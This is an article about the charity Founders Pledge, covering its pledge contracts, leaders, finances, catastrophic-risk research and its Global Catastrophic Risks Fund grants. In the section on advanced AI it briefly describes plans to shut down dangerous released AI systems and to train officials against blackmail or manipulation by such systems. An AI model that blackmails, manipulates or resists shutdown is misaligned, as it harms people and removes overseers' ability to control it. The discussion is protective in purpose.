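# Founders Pledge: its leaders, its researchers and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

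## How the pledge works and who runs Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge is a London charity whose members promise to give away part of the money they make when they sell their companies. Most members founded or invest in technology firms. The charity launched in 2015. By April 2025, it had over 2,050 members in more than 45 countries, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*. Its staff research charities, advise members on where to give, and run accounts and pooled funds that pass donations to recipients.

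Some of that work concerns global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The risks it covers are war between the great powers (chiefly the United States, China and Russia), nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, or GCR Fund, is a pooled fund that anyone can donate to and that Founders Pledge staff spend on reducing these dangers. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, started in 2021, invests donations now so that they can be spent later to benefit future generations. Both funds are part of the GCR Program, which also includes research on these risks and advice to members who prefer to give directly.

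### From signature to payment

A founder who signs the pledge promises to give a chosen share of their personal proceeds to charity once their company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Founders usually sign years before there is any money to give. Emily Hoble, who leads the team that recruits members, writes in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that signing takes two minutes. The company is not a party to the pledge, so no board or investor has to agree.

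The minimum share is now 5%, up from 2% in 2016, when Talks.cam's *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years* advertised a Cambridge lecture by David Goldberg, then co-founder and chief executive. The average is over 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, and some serial entrepreneurs pledge 100%.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of a firm, has pledged 5% of the proceeds, and the firm sells for $100 million. The founder receives $10 million and owes charity $500,000. If later funding rounds had diluted the founder's holding to 6%, the founder would owe $300,000. Members can also pledge a percentage that rises with their proceeds. Someone who pledged 10% of the first $5 million and 50% of anything above it would owe $3 million on $10 million. If the company fails, or the founder never makes money from the shares, the pledge is void.

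Not every sale pays out at once. Goldberg described three kinds of sale to Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, whose staff recorded them in *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017). In a full exit, the founder gets cash or easily sold shares and can pay immediately. In a partial exit, the founder sells only some of the holding. In a structured exit, a buyer takes the whole company but holds back part of the founder's money for years. Goldberg also said that a startup is usually sold about seven years after its first big venture round. Much of the money that founders pledged in 2021 would therefore not be due until about 2028, if ever.

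The timing of a gift also affects the donor's tax. In the United States and Britain, a donor who gives certain kinds of shares, instead of selling them and giving the cash, pays no capital gains tax on them and can deduct their market value from income. In an illustration from around 2020, Founders Pledge described a Californian founder who expects $50 million from a sale and wants to give $5 million. Giving the $5 million as private stock before the sale would cost her about $600,000 after tax, roughly a quarter of what the same gift would cost in cash. She could give $16 million of stock for an effective cost of $5 million. Staff used the example to persuade members to pledge more, and it is a good argument for that, though the government covers much of the difference in lost tax revenue.

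The founder then chooses where the money goes. As Goldberg described the process in 2017, the research director interviewed the founder about values and interests, then sent a tailored list of recommendations six to eight weeks later. Members can fulfil the pledge without giving to any charity the researchers recommend. They may give to any nonprofit anywhere, including their own foundation, and don't have to use Founders Pledge's accounts. Some gifts to advocacy groups count toward the pledge, but gifts to candidates and political parties do not.

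The 2016 lecture notice described the pledges as "legally binding", which sets them apart from most public promises by the rich. American courts almost always enforce charitable pledges, even when the donor got nothing in return. The contract settles how much a member gives but leaves the recipient open, so Founders Pledge cannot count on receiving any of the money. In Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), the trustees count a pledge as income only when money arrives, because a member might pay through a private foundation or another charity instead. Staff describe their own role more gently, as an "accountability partner".

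### Goldberg, Monico and the trustees

The charity grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs. Founders Pledge Ltd registered as a charity on 15 June 2015, according to its register entry, which still lists an older name, Founders Forum for Good.

Goldberg is usually credited with founding Founders Pledge, and he has written that he "began building" it in 2015. But he used the title "co-founder" for a decade, and Founders Pledge's *Dafna Bonas* describes Bonas as "founding CEO and co-founder". Bonas is an entrepreneur who had earlier launched the web portal Excite in Europe. By 2025 the charity listed her as an adviser.

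Goldberg studied at UCLA and earned a master's in international relations at Cambridge. From early on, he drew on effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to find where a donation does the most good. Two of its student groups hosted the 2016 lecture. A year later he told Open Philanthropy that Founders Pledge based its recommendations partly on the work of other evaluators, including GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both close to the movement. The movement also sent founders to him through its main website, which lists *Take the Founders Pledge* among the things a sympathetic professional can do.

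In early 2026 Charlotte Monico, who had been chief operating officer for six years, succeeded Goldberg as chief executive, and he became Founder and President. In Founders Pledge's *Change and Continuity*, he wrote that the move would free him to work where he thought he had the most leverage, on large partnerships, new strategies and Pledge Ventures. The charity owns 45% of Pledge Ventures, a venture capital company that has promised it a donation every year. He described Monico as "first and foremost a strategist" with a deep knowledge of operations, and added that not much would change for members and grantees.

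Monico began her career at Boston Consulting Group, led finance and personnel teams at Google, and helped the cloud-computing firm Cloudreach through its early growth, according to her Founders Pledge biography. She has degrees from Cambridge and Harvard Business School. She signed the pledge herself when she joined as a member in 2018, before she worked there. Matt Lerner heads research.

A board of trustees, chaired by Vikrant Bhargava, oversees them. Neither Goldberg nor Monico is on it. The trustees approve budgets, policies and the chief executive's pay, and leave operations to the staff. A new trustee needs two sponsors on the board and a two-thirds vote. Every grant needs approval from the trustees or from senior staff acting for them. Written thresholds set who can approve which grants, and staff are supposed to bring anything risky or novel to the board. This arrangement is ordinary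 for a charity this size, but it means that the quality of most grants depends on employees' judgment, and the trustees check the system more than the individual choices.

### What members have promised and what they have given

Founders Pledge publishes three totals that are easy to confuse. Its members had pledged over $12 billion by March 2026, according to its donor brochure *Give more, better* (2026). They had given over $1.7 billion to charities of every kind, almost $298 million of it in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Funding high-impact global change* (2026). Members and the wider public together had given $493 million to charities and funds that Founders Pledge's researchers recommend, $196 million of it in 2025.

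Sources differ on the second figure. The brochure gives $1.8 billion for the same month, and Goldberg wrote of "more than $2B" when he announced the new chief executive. The third figure is better supported. The trustees reported $298 million for recommended charities up to the end of 2024, and adding the $196 million from 2025 gives almost exactly the later total. This total is not a subset of the $1.7 billion, because it includes gifts from people who never signed a pledge.

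Founders Pledge has many members, but most of the money given on its recommendation comes from a small number of donors. The trustees list this dependence among the charity's main risks. In 2024 recommended charities received more than $143 million, over $85 million of it through what Founders Pledge calls Philanthropy Partnerships, in which very rich donors help set the research questions.

In 2017 Goldberg gave the formula behind totals like the $12 billion: the company's valuation times the member's shareholding times the percentage pledged. The founder in the example above would have added $500,000 to the total when investors valued the firm at $100 million. If the firm later sold for $20 million, the charities would get $100,000. In September 2017 the total stood at about $338 million, and the 29 exits up to then were worth an expected $18.24 million. Some of that gap was due to the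 seven-year wait, but nobody could know how much.

### Who pays for the staff

Founders Pledge takes no cut of pledges and charges no membership fee, so it has to raise money for salaries. In 2024 it had 64 employees and spent about £7.1 million on support costs, including £5.3 million on staff.

According to the trustees, non-members supplied 47% of the money for running costs that year, which leaves 53% for members. The charity's website gave a lower figure for members, "over 30%" in 2024, and an earlier version of the same page, Founders Pledge's *Our story* as it stood in January 2025, gave over 40% for 2023. The trustees' figure is probably the one to trust, because they signed their report in September 2025, later than either version of the page. By either account, non-members pay a good part of the running costs. One donor who gave an eight-figure sum in 2024, nearly all of it for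 climate work, set aside 4.8% for running costs, roughly half a million dollars or more.

Founders Pledge's most persistent outside backer has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge announced a $4 million grant from Open Philanthropy on 7 April 2025 in its *Latest news*. Open Philanthropy's records list six other grants totalling about $11.3 million, the largest being $5.2 million in 2018. Three of the six came from its budget for building the field of global catastrophic risks, years before most AI founders had wealth to pledge. Founders Pledge's grants for 2024 also include £5 million to Open Philanthropy Advisors. Because money has moved in both directions, praise from either organisation for the other should carry somewhat less weight.

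### The AI fortunes of 2026

New pledges have grown sharply as AI companies have made their founders very rich on paper. In 2024, 130 new members pledged $549 million, about $4.2 million each. Wired reported in August 2026 that yearly pledges had risen from $400 million in 2023 to $4 billion so far in 2026, and that AI founders accounted for a third of all the money ever pledged.

David Silver led Google DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error) and left to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round*, he promised to give away everything he makes from his shares in the company, the largest pledge in the charity's history. Tech.eu expected it to come to "multiple billions". Investors had just valued the whole company at $5.1 billion, so the pledge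 would be worth $2 billion today only if Silver owned about 40% of it. With a smaller stake, it would reach that amount only if the company grew in value.

Half of the critics' case is that these are paper valuations, which have proved misleading before. Members had pledged $2.7 billion by about 2020 and nearly $11 billion by the end of 2024. If 2023 and 2024 together brought in less than $1 billion, then roughly $7 billion must have come from the two years around the venture capital peak of 2021, or from marking up older pledges. Many startups from those years will never sell at the prices investors gave them at the time.

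The other concern is moral. Someone who gets rich by building AI and then pays to limit the damage is repairing harm they partly caused, and may earn goodwill for the company in the meantime. Silver is a very clear example, because Ineffable's stated mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", while the GCR Fund spends other people's money on addressing the dangers of advanced AI.

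Wired's introduction, as it appears in WorldPing's *These AI Barons Are Ready to Give Away Their Fortunes*, asked what to make of "a multi-billion-dollar pinky promise". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the AI company's seven founders hold about $99 billion in stock and have promised 80% of their wealth, but that the company's filing describes the promise as voluntary and revocable. The Founders Pledge contract answers the "pinky promise" charge because a court could enforce it against a member who sells and then has second thoughts. It does not address the other complaints. A pledge of 5% is worth nothing if the company is worthless, and a member may endow a university library whether they want to repair a harm or ignore it.

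### Goldberg on money that waits

Charities may still have to wait after a member sells and pays in full, because many members will pay into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose a charity later. In August 2026, Goldberg and Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, criticized the way these accounts work. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) write in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion. About a quarter of the assets go out each year, but a substantial part of that goes to other donor-advised funds.

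Allardice and Goldberg blame the incentives rather than the donors. Donors get the tax benefit the day they contribute, and nothing then pushes them to decide where the money should go. Providers usually earn a fee on the assets they hold, so they lose income whenever money goes to a charity. Private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. Allardice and Goldberg point to proposed reforms aimed at accounts that have been dormant for years, and they want more providers that build their business around making grants.

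The argument's main weakness is that a 25% payout is five times the legal minimum for foundations, and may well exceed that minimum even after subtracting transfers between accounts. The argument works better for dormant accounts, which an average doesn't reveal, than for the system as a whole. Both men also work for organisations that would benefit if donors acted faster.

Founders Pledge sells a donor-advised fund itself, and the criticism partly applies to its prices. The Premium version charges 0.45% a year on the first $500,000 and less above that, so a balance of $1 million costs $3,750 a year. Goldberg objects to this kind of fee on assets, although Founders Pledge cuts or waives it when the donor makes grants to recommended charities. The Core version has no administrative fee. Founders Pledge puts the balance in a money market fund and keeps the gain (or bears the loss) for its own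 running costs, so it can earn more the longer a member takes to decide where to give. If the fund yielded 4%, $1 million left untouched for a year would bring the charity $40,000, more than ten times the Premium fee.

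## How the researchers chose which catastrophic risks to fund

The staff who spend the GCR Fund work from a handful of long reports, mostly by Stephen Clare, Christian Ruhl and Tom Barnes. The reports cover different subjects but share much of their reasoning. The worst catastrophes do a disproportionate share of the harm, and work on them is badly underfunded. Rivalry between great powers makes several of these catastrophes more likely, so a fairly small grant that helps rival governments understand each other might reduce several risks at once.

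### Rivalry as a common cause

Founders Pledge published its *Great power conflict report* before launching the GCR Fund in 2022, and based the fund on it. The summary lists no author, but Clare, who was an applied researcher at Founders Pledge, probably wrote the report.

The report puts the chance of a major war, meaning one at least as large as World War II, at about one in three over the next hundred years. That figure combines three models using subjective weights. The first uses the historical average of roughly two major wars a century. The second draws the size of each war from a distribution with a very long tail, so that the worst wars kill thousands of times more people than the average one. The third assumes that war has become much less likely since 1945.

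The blend must give the hopeful model heavy weight, because at two major wars a century, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years would be about 86%. Later work at Founders Pledge gives some reason to doubt the hopeful model. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who found that the peace since 1945 would not be very surprising even if the old rate still held. At that rate, 78 years without a major war would happen about one time in five. Clare (2023), in *Great power conflict*, put the chance of a great power conflict this century at 45%, a higher figure over a shorter period.

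The report's account of how rivalry leads to disaster mattered more to the fund. It lists five routes: failure to cooperate on some other global danger, a technological accident, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. By its estimates, most of the risk comes from failed cooperation and from new technologies such as advanced AI, so the United States and China could do enormous damage without going to war.

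The recommendation was to fund research and diplomacy on new technologies, especially Track II talks. These are meetings between unofficial representatives of rival states, such as scientists or businesspeople. Track 1.5 talks also include some officials. The idea is that participants learn what the other side fears, or how it would interpret a military move, and pass that knowledge on to their governments. Some of them will hold office later, and Founders Pledge now describes the participants as "current, former, and likely future officials". The talks matter most when official channels have broken down.

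These dialogues are also cheap. In 2023 Ruhl knew of only one that focused on US-China strategic nuclear issues, hosted by the Pacific Forum, a research institute. He thought another would cost about $250,000 a year.

It is much less clear whether the talks change what governments do. States have strong reasons to compete, and better communication leaves most of them in place. In 2023, Ruhl and Clare were working together on this problem for what became Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, published jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The report describes seven effects of technological competition, which raise the risk of war, make accidents more likely or spread dangerous technologies. It also says that even the direction of some effects is uncertain, and that the biggest concern is whether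 philanthropists can do anything about them.

That report started from a claim by the philosopher William MacAskill that most of the risk humanity faces comes from hot or cold war between great powers. The report broadly supported the claim, but it was not an independent test, because Clare had worked with MacAskill on the book that contains it.

### Why the biggest nuclear wars come first

Ruhl, who also managed the GCR Fund at the time, published his guide to nuclear philanthropy in July 2023. He acknowledges that the chance of nuclear war is very uncertain, and that specialists disagree about what its effects would be and which policies would help. Pooling several estimates gives a chance of about 1% a year, but one expert's range runs from 0.1% to 10%. Ruhl thinks donors can still act sensibly, because they can be fairly sure that large nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small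 ones.

Ruhl cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who modelled a war between India and Pakistan fought with a hundred bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They estimated 27 million direct deaths. More than 250 million others could starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people, so multiplying its death toll by a hundred gives only 7 to 14 million deaths.

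Scientists dispute the starvation figure, which accounts for most of the disproportion. Ruhl halves it to allow for their doubts, which still leaves more than 100 million dead, but this is generous to his argument. Reisner and colleagues modelled the same war in 2018 and found little cooling outside the polar regions, which would rule out most of the famine. The 27 million direct deaths would be only two to four times what simple multiplication gives. Ruhl's case is stronger for an all-out war between the United States and Russia, where hundreds of millions could die from the direct effects and civilisation might collapse.

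Meanwhile nuclear security was losing its largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which had given about $15 million of the $47 million that philanthropists spent on the field each year. The great power conflict report had described nuclear issues as relatively well funded, at least compared with emerging technologies, but by 2023 one rich donor could have doubled the field's budget.

Ruhl's top recommendation was research on deterrence among three nuclear powers, which he calls the "three body problem". Cold War theories of deterrence mostly assumed two sides. The United States now expects to face two rivals with large arsenals, because the Pentagon projected in 2022 that China could have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Ruhl suggested spending $1 million to $10 million a year across several institutions, including conservative ones that a Republican administration might listen to, and adding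 Track II talks among the three powers.

### After the first nuclear weapon

Ruhl's most distinctive argument concerns work "to the right of boom", meaning the part of a timeline after the first nuclear explosion. This work includes efforts to stop a limited nuclear war from growing, to negotiate its end, and to keep survivors fed. Arms control, disarmament and most diplomacy are to the left. Hotlines between capitals, which Ruhl covered in a separate report, belong partly on the right, because leaders who want to stop a war need a way to talk.

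Ruhl argues that most of the expected harm from nuclear war would come after the first weapon goes off. Civilisation would survive a war that stopped after one detonation, horrific as that would be, but it might not survive one that escalated. He also argues that prevention will probably fail at some point. A 1% yearly risk adds up to about 39% over fifty years, and the Cold War produced several near misses. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo, but the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree. Ruhl concludes that donors should prepare for the failure of deterrence as well as try to prevent it.

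Few nuclear grants fund "right of boom" work, which deals with what happens after a nuclear weapon is used. Ruhl went through a database of peace and security grants and counted every nuclear grant that might qualify. They came to at most one-thirtieth of the total. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that even this seemed too high. Acton's explanation was that people on the left don't want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, because that could justify building new weapons, and people on the right don't want to look like Dr. Strangelove.

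If donors avoid a subject for reasons that have nothing to do with its value, they have probably missed good opportunities, so neglect can be a reason to give. Ruhl treats the thirtyfold gap as a possible "impact multiplier", meaning a feature that makes one grant more effective than another. But thirty times less money doesn't make a grant thirty times more useful unless the two kinds of work are about equally important and equally likely to succeed. The gap also leaves out government spending. US Strategic Command plans for how a nuclear war would go, but Ruhl could not establish how much it spends on such questions, and much of that spending is secret.

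He doubts it is a lot. In the 1970s the strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's leading experts on ending a nuclear war. When someone asked how that could be, Kahn said he had assigned two junior people to the subject for a couple of days.

One objection is that planning to limit a nuclear war could make one look winnable, and so more likely. Ruhl calls this a fair concern but offers several replies. Wars can begin by accident, whatever leaders believe about winning them. Civil defence might make an attacker less sure of what a strike would achieve, and therefore less willing to launch one. More popular causes, such as disarmament, carry risks too, because some countries that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones, which could be worse. He also says that whether such planning makes war more likely is a good subject for right-of-boom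 research.

The last reply is weak because the objection is partly to doing the research at all. The others show only that the work could be worth its risks. Suppose such planning cut the expected damage from a nuclear war by 20%. It would still do good on balance if it made war 10% more likely, but a 25% increase would cancel the benefit. Nobody has good estimates of either number. A study of how to negotiate a ceasefire seems much less likely to tempt a leader into war than a large shelter programme or a missile defence system, and Ruhl's category covers all three.

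Another objection is that the first use of any nuclear weapon would break a taboo and open the way to many more. If so, preventing that first use would matter much more than Ruhl thinks. He finds the historical evidence mixed. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed in World War II, but Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s did not lead other countries to follow.

A commenter called Caruso went further in June 2024 and told Founders Pledge that it did "more harm than good" by suggesting that a limited nuclear exchange was possible. Ruhl's guide doesn't assume that a war would stay limited. He writes that researchers might find it almost never would, which would make other right-of-boom work look less promising.

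Founders Pledge asked two outside experts to review the guide, and both praised it. They were James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University, whose work Ruhl draws on, and Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy. Longview later co-founded a group of nuclear funders with Founders Pledge, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Both reviewers know the subject well, but neither was likely to be the guide's toughest critic.

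### Pandemics and advanced AI

Ruhl applied the same reasoning to disease in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, which he was finishing in September 2023. A few very large pandemics outweigh many small ones, and governments spend billions on health security but give little attention to the most extreme cases. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, told Ruhl that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" after COVID-19.

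Ruhl advises donors to concentrate on engineered pathogens, which people could design to be worse than anything in nature. He also advises them to prefer defences that work against any pathogen, such as better protective equipment, germicidal lights, and genetic sequencing that could detect an unfamiliar disease early. He wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders.

In practice, he writes, this often means putting prevention ahead of response, because he is unsure that vaccines and drugs would work against a pathogen designed to cause a catastrophe. Both here and in the nuclear guide, he is looking for whatever would still help in the worst outcomes, though the two approaches may seem inconsistent.

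Barnes wrote the guide to AI. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick, joined Founders Pledge in 2021, and worked on AI policy inside the British government in 2024. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* says his main lesson from that job was that governments were not ready for the dangers ahead.

In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Barnes (2024) argued that companies were racing to build dangerous systems and that philanthropists had to act where governments and firms would not. He recommended one organisation for each of four areas: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for building global resilience, the Institute for Law and AI for improving government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination between major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research. The Effective Institutions Project's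 work includes connecting major AI labs with safety researchers. Two of the four, FAR AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received grants in 2026.

Resilience is the closest AI counterpart to right of boom. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares resilience to fitting a building with alarms and extinguishers as well as trying to prevent fires. It calls for plans to shut down a dangerous system after its release, and for training to help key officials resist blackmail or manipulation by such a system. It also argues that resilience is probably easier to achieve than prevention, because competition pushes companies and states to release systems quickly. But the same competition would make it costly to switch off a system that many businesses had come to rely on.

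Parts of the 2024 guide are out of date. Barnes expected highly capable general AI within a couple of decades and thought it possible within a few years. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the risks as "no longer hypothetical". It cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own, faster and more reliably than most human specialists. Resilience has also begun to attract much richer funders. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, presents it as the OpenAI Foundation's next major programme. The case for calling resilience neglected is therefore weaker, though the need for it has probably grown.

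When Barnes announced the guide on a forum for effective altruists, the most detailed criticism came from a commenter, Matthew Barnett. Barnes had argued that AI companies cut corners because society bears the harm from their mistakes. Barnett replied that developers would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so their real problem was not knowing what their systems would do. The difference matters for policy because a tax might correct a bad incentive but would do little to help developers understand their systems. Barnes's argument still largely holds. Developers do have something to lose, as Barnett says, but a company that counts only its own losses ignores those of several billion other people.

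Barnett also rejected the claim in the guide's technical version that humanity must align a powerful AI correctly on the first try. He expected many weaker systems to come first, and researchers to learn from them how hard the problem is. He also thought an AI with strange goals might pursue them through trade and the law, as most people do. His first point is a good reason to study each generation of models closely, but it is less reassuring if capabilities grow faster than researchers can learn from the models. Barnes answered a question about terminology in the same thread but did not respond to these objections.

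### Measuring a war that does not happen

It is hard to tell whether these grants work, because the catastrophes they aim to prevent probably wouldn't have happened in any given year anyway. Suppose a programme of talks halved the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, which would be an astonishing success. The chance of twenty years without a nuclear war would rise from 82% to 90%. If someone initially thought the talks were equally likely to have this effect or none, they would be only about 53% sure that the talks had worked after twenty years without a nuclear war.

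Ruhl compares grants with each other instead of trying to estimate their absolute impact. A donor may never know how many lives a grant saves, but can still ask whether it concerns the largest wars, whether other funders neglect the work, and whether it could influence a government's much larger budget. A grant that does well on all three should be better than one that does well on none. In September 2023 another researcher in the field told him that the path from a report to an averted death has many steps, any of which can fail. Ruhl agreed that this was difficult, but thought that refining the comparisons was the best way forward and that ambitious work in global health faced the same problem.

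That last comparison is limited, because someone who lobbies for a better malaria policy can eventually count malaria deaths, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war has no similar measure. A ranking of grants also doesn't show whether the best nuclear grant is worth making, or whether the money would be better spent on bed nets.

Ruhl attempts an absolute estimate in an appendix, but warns readers not to take it literally. He imagines donors doubling the $32.1 million that went to nuclear security in 2021, and assumes that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%. He says the whole calculation depends on that guess. For example, suppose that a war killing 900 million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Cutting that risk by 1% would save an average of 9,000 lives a year, at about $3,600 each. That is slightly less than the $3,845 per life that Ruhl uses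 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. If the extra money cut the risk by only 0.1%, the cost would be about $36,000 per life.

The best historical evidence in the nuclear guide comes from the early 1990s. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a Harvard report on what might happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering a law on the problem, and the report's lead author, Ash Carter, helped draft it. The United States went on to spend more than $5 billion on the resulting programme, which eliminated over 7,500 warheads. Ruhl credits the foundations' $10 million investment with 10% of that spending, which works out at $50 of public money for each dollar they gave.

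The 10% is another guess, and Ruhl picked a famous success. A fair average would also include the reports that no senator read. Still, investigators could count the warheads and trace how the law came about. Founders Pledge can check similar things for its own grants, such as whether a dialogue took place, who attended, and whether officials used what they learned, but it still has to judge how much any of that lowers the chance of war.

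## How the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is run and what it paid for up to 2025

Founders Pledge opened the GCR Fund in October 2022. Ruhl, posting as christian.r, announced it in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) and went on to manage it. He had come to Founders Pledge from Perry World House, a global affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania.

It is less clear when Ruhl stopped co-leading the fund. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Christian Ruhl*, he joined that much larger funder in June 2025 to work on biosecurity and pandemics. But Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists him as "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". If both are right, he helped lead the fund for more than six months while working for Coefficient Giving.

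On 28 January 2026, Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced Prescott as a new lead. She has a doctorate in molecular biology from Oxford and had worked as an American diplomat, a Georgetown faculty member and a program director at the US National Academies. By late July, though, *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* listed Matt Lerner as Program Lead and Sammy Martin and Eli Sepulveda as the rest of the team. Prescott was not listed, and the September version named the same team. Yet in November her staff biography, *Libbie Prescott*, still described her as overseeing the fund, so the website left it unclear who was in charge that autumn.

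Lerner has run the whole research team since July 2021 and was previously a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the Economist. Martin, now a senior researcher, joined in 2025 after forecasting catastrophic AI risks at the Transformative Futures Institute. Sepulveda has been a research assistant since October 2024 and studies at UCLA. None of their biographies lists a job in government or diplomacy, which is a gap for a fund that specialises in talks between rival states, though staff consult former officials and outside experts.

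### From a gap to a grant

Charities can't normally apply to the fund. Staff look for projects themselves and review possible grants every quarter, but they can pay sooner if something is urgent, according to *Founders Pledge*, the fund's page on the donation site Every.org. Founders Pledge covers the cost of managing the fund, so donations go entirely to grantees.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, Founders Pledge lists six criteria for choosing grants. Staff consider whether the work would happen without the grant, whether it fills a funding gap, how strong the organisation is, whether trusted partners are involved, and whether an opportunity might soon close. They also consider whether the grant could do harm, for example by spreading information that would help someone build a weapon.

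Founders Pledge has not published weights for the criteria, and two of them often conflict, because a project that other funders have overlooked is often one that no trusted partner can vouch for. Not accepting applications saves a very small team a lot of reading, but it makes this conflict worse because staff will mostly hear about projects from people they already know.

When the fund opened, Founders Pledge promised in *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) to publish short summaries of its grants and the reasons for them. The summaries explain what the money is for and why the problem matters, but they mostly leave out which other projects staff considered and what result would count as a failure.

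Ruhl (2023), in *Election Candidate*, described the fund's approach as "hits-based", which means accepting many disappointing grants for the sake of a few large successes. This is a reasonable way to fund policy work, but it makes the fund hard to judge. If each grant had a 5% chance of a major success, ten grants would produce none about 60% of the time.

When staff find a need that nobody is meeting, they sometimes design a project and recruit someone to run it. Their main example is the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a twice-yearly meeting for people who organise unofficial talks between the United States and China, Russia or India. Different think tanks had started these talks separately, and current and former policymakers had complained to staff that nobody coordinated them and that it was hard to see what was going on. According to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’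 Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several meetings on similar topics, while other important topics got little attention.

Staff took the idea to the US National Academy of Sciences and designed the forum with the Academy in 2024. They chose the Academy for its standing in Washington. Congress chartered it, and it can work with administrations of either party. The grant was $429,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. At each meeting, organisers describe what they learned from recent talks, as far as their confidentiality rules allow. Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council are meant to attend, along with the main funders, and the group plans future talks.

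A meeting is a sensible way to address poor coordination, but this one was expensive compared with the work it coordinates. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel talks involving the United States, and the grant equals 11% to 43% of that, though it may cover more than one year. Other funders have since contributed, which suggests that people outside Founders Pledge also see the need. Founders Pledge has not yet pointed to a government decision that resulted from the meetings.

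### The first grants

The fund granted $322,170 in 2023, its first full year, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Its staff moved more money through advised grants, which they find and assess but outside donors pay for. The three advised grants on the fund's page total $5.7 million, while the fund's own grants totaled $3.57 million by the end of 2025.

One of the three gave the Pacific Forum $200,000 in September 2023 for its US-China talks on nuclear strategy. The forum had lost its US government funding in 2019, and the new money let the two sides meet in person for the first time in five years. Another gave $2.504 million in January 2024 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to launch a project called "Averting Armageddon".

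The largest grant, of $3 million, was seed funding for a new organisation in October 2023. This was probably the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which Founders Pledge says it helped launch with an advised grant. That organisation has since released a free tool for screening DNA orders, one of the defences Ruhl recommended in his biosecurity guide.

The fund also joined six Founders Pledge members in giving $550,000 to Global Shield, a new group that lobbies governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophes. In September 2024 Global Shield held a policy summit that members of Congress attended. Founders Pledge says the group also worked with Congress to require a review of the plans that keep the government running in a disaster. Of the results Founders Pledge reports, this requirement is the closest to a change in policy.

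Founders Pledge also mentions that the RAND Corporation published an assessment of catastrophic risks after the summit. That is weaker evidence, because the summit was about carrying out a law Congress had already passed, and the assessment might well have appeared anyway.

The fund gave some of its early money to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies military technology. In early 2024 the lab's researchers presented what Founders Pledge calls the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI labs evade American export controls on advanced chips. The finding is useful to governments, but the fund aims to ease rivalry between the two countries, and the finding seems more likely to lead to tighter controls than to better relations.

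Other grants supported a possible international agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons, and a campaign by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to stockpile better protective equipment.

### Ten grants in 2025

The fund made ten grants in 2025, worth about $1.68 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy** | **$930,000** | |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | New talks among the US, China and Russia on nuclear weapons and strategy |
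| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and on AI in biology |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on highly capable AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for officials on US-China AI talks |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Nuclear talks between pairs of rival states |
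| **Research and journalism** | **$500,000** | |
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and a year's salary for one journalist |
| **Capacity** | **$250,000** | |
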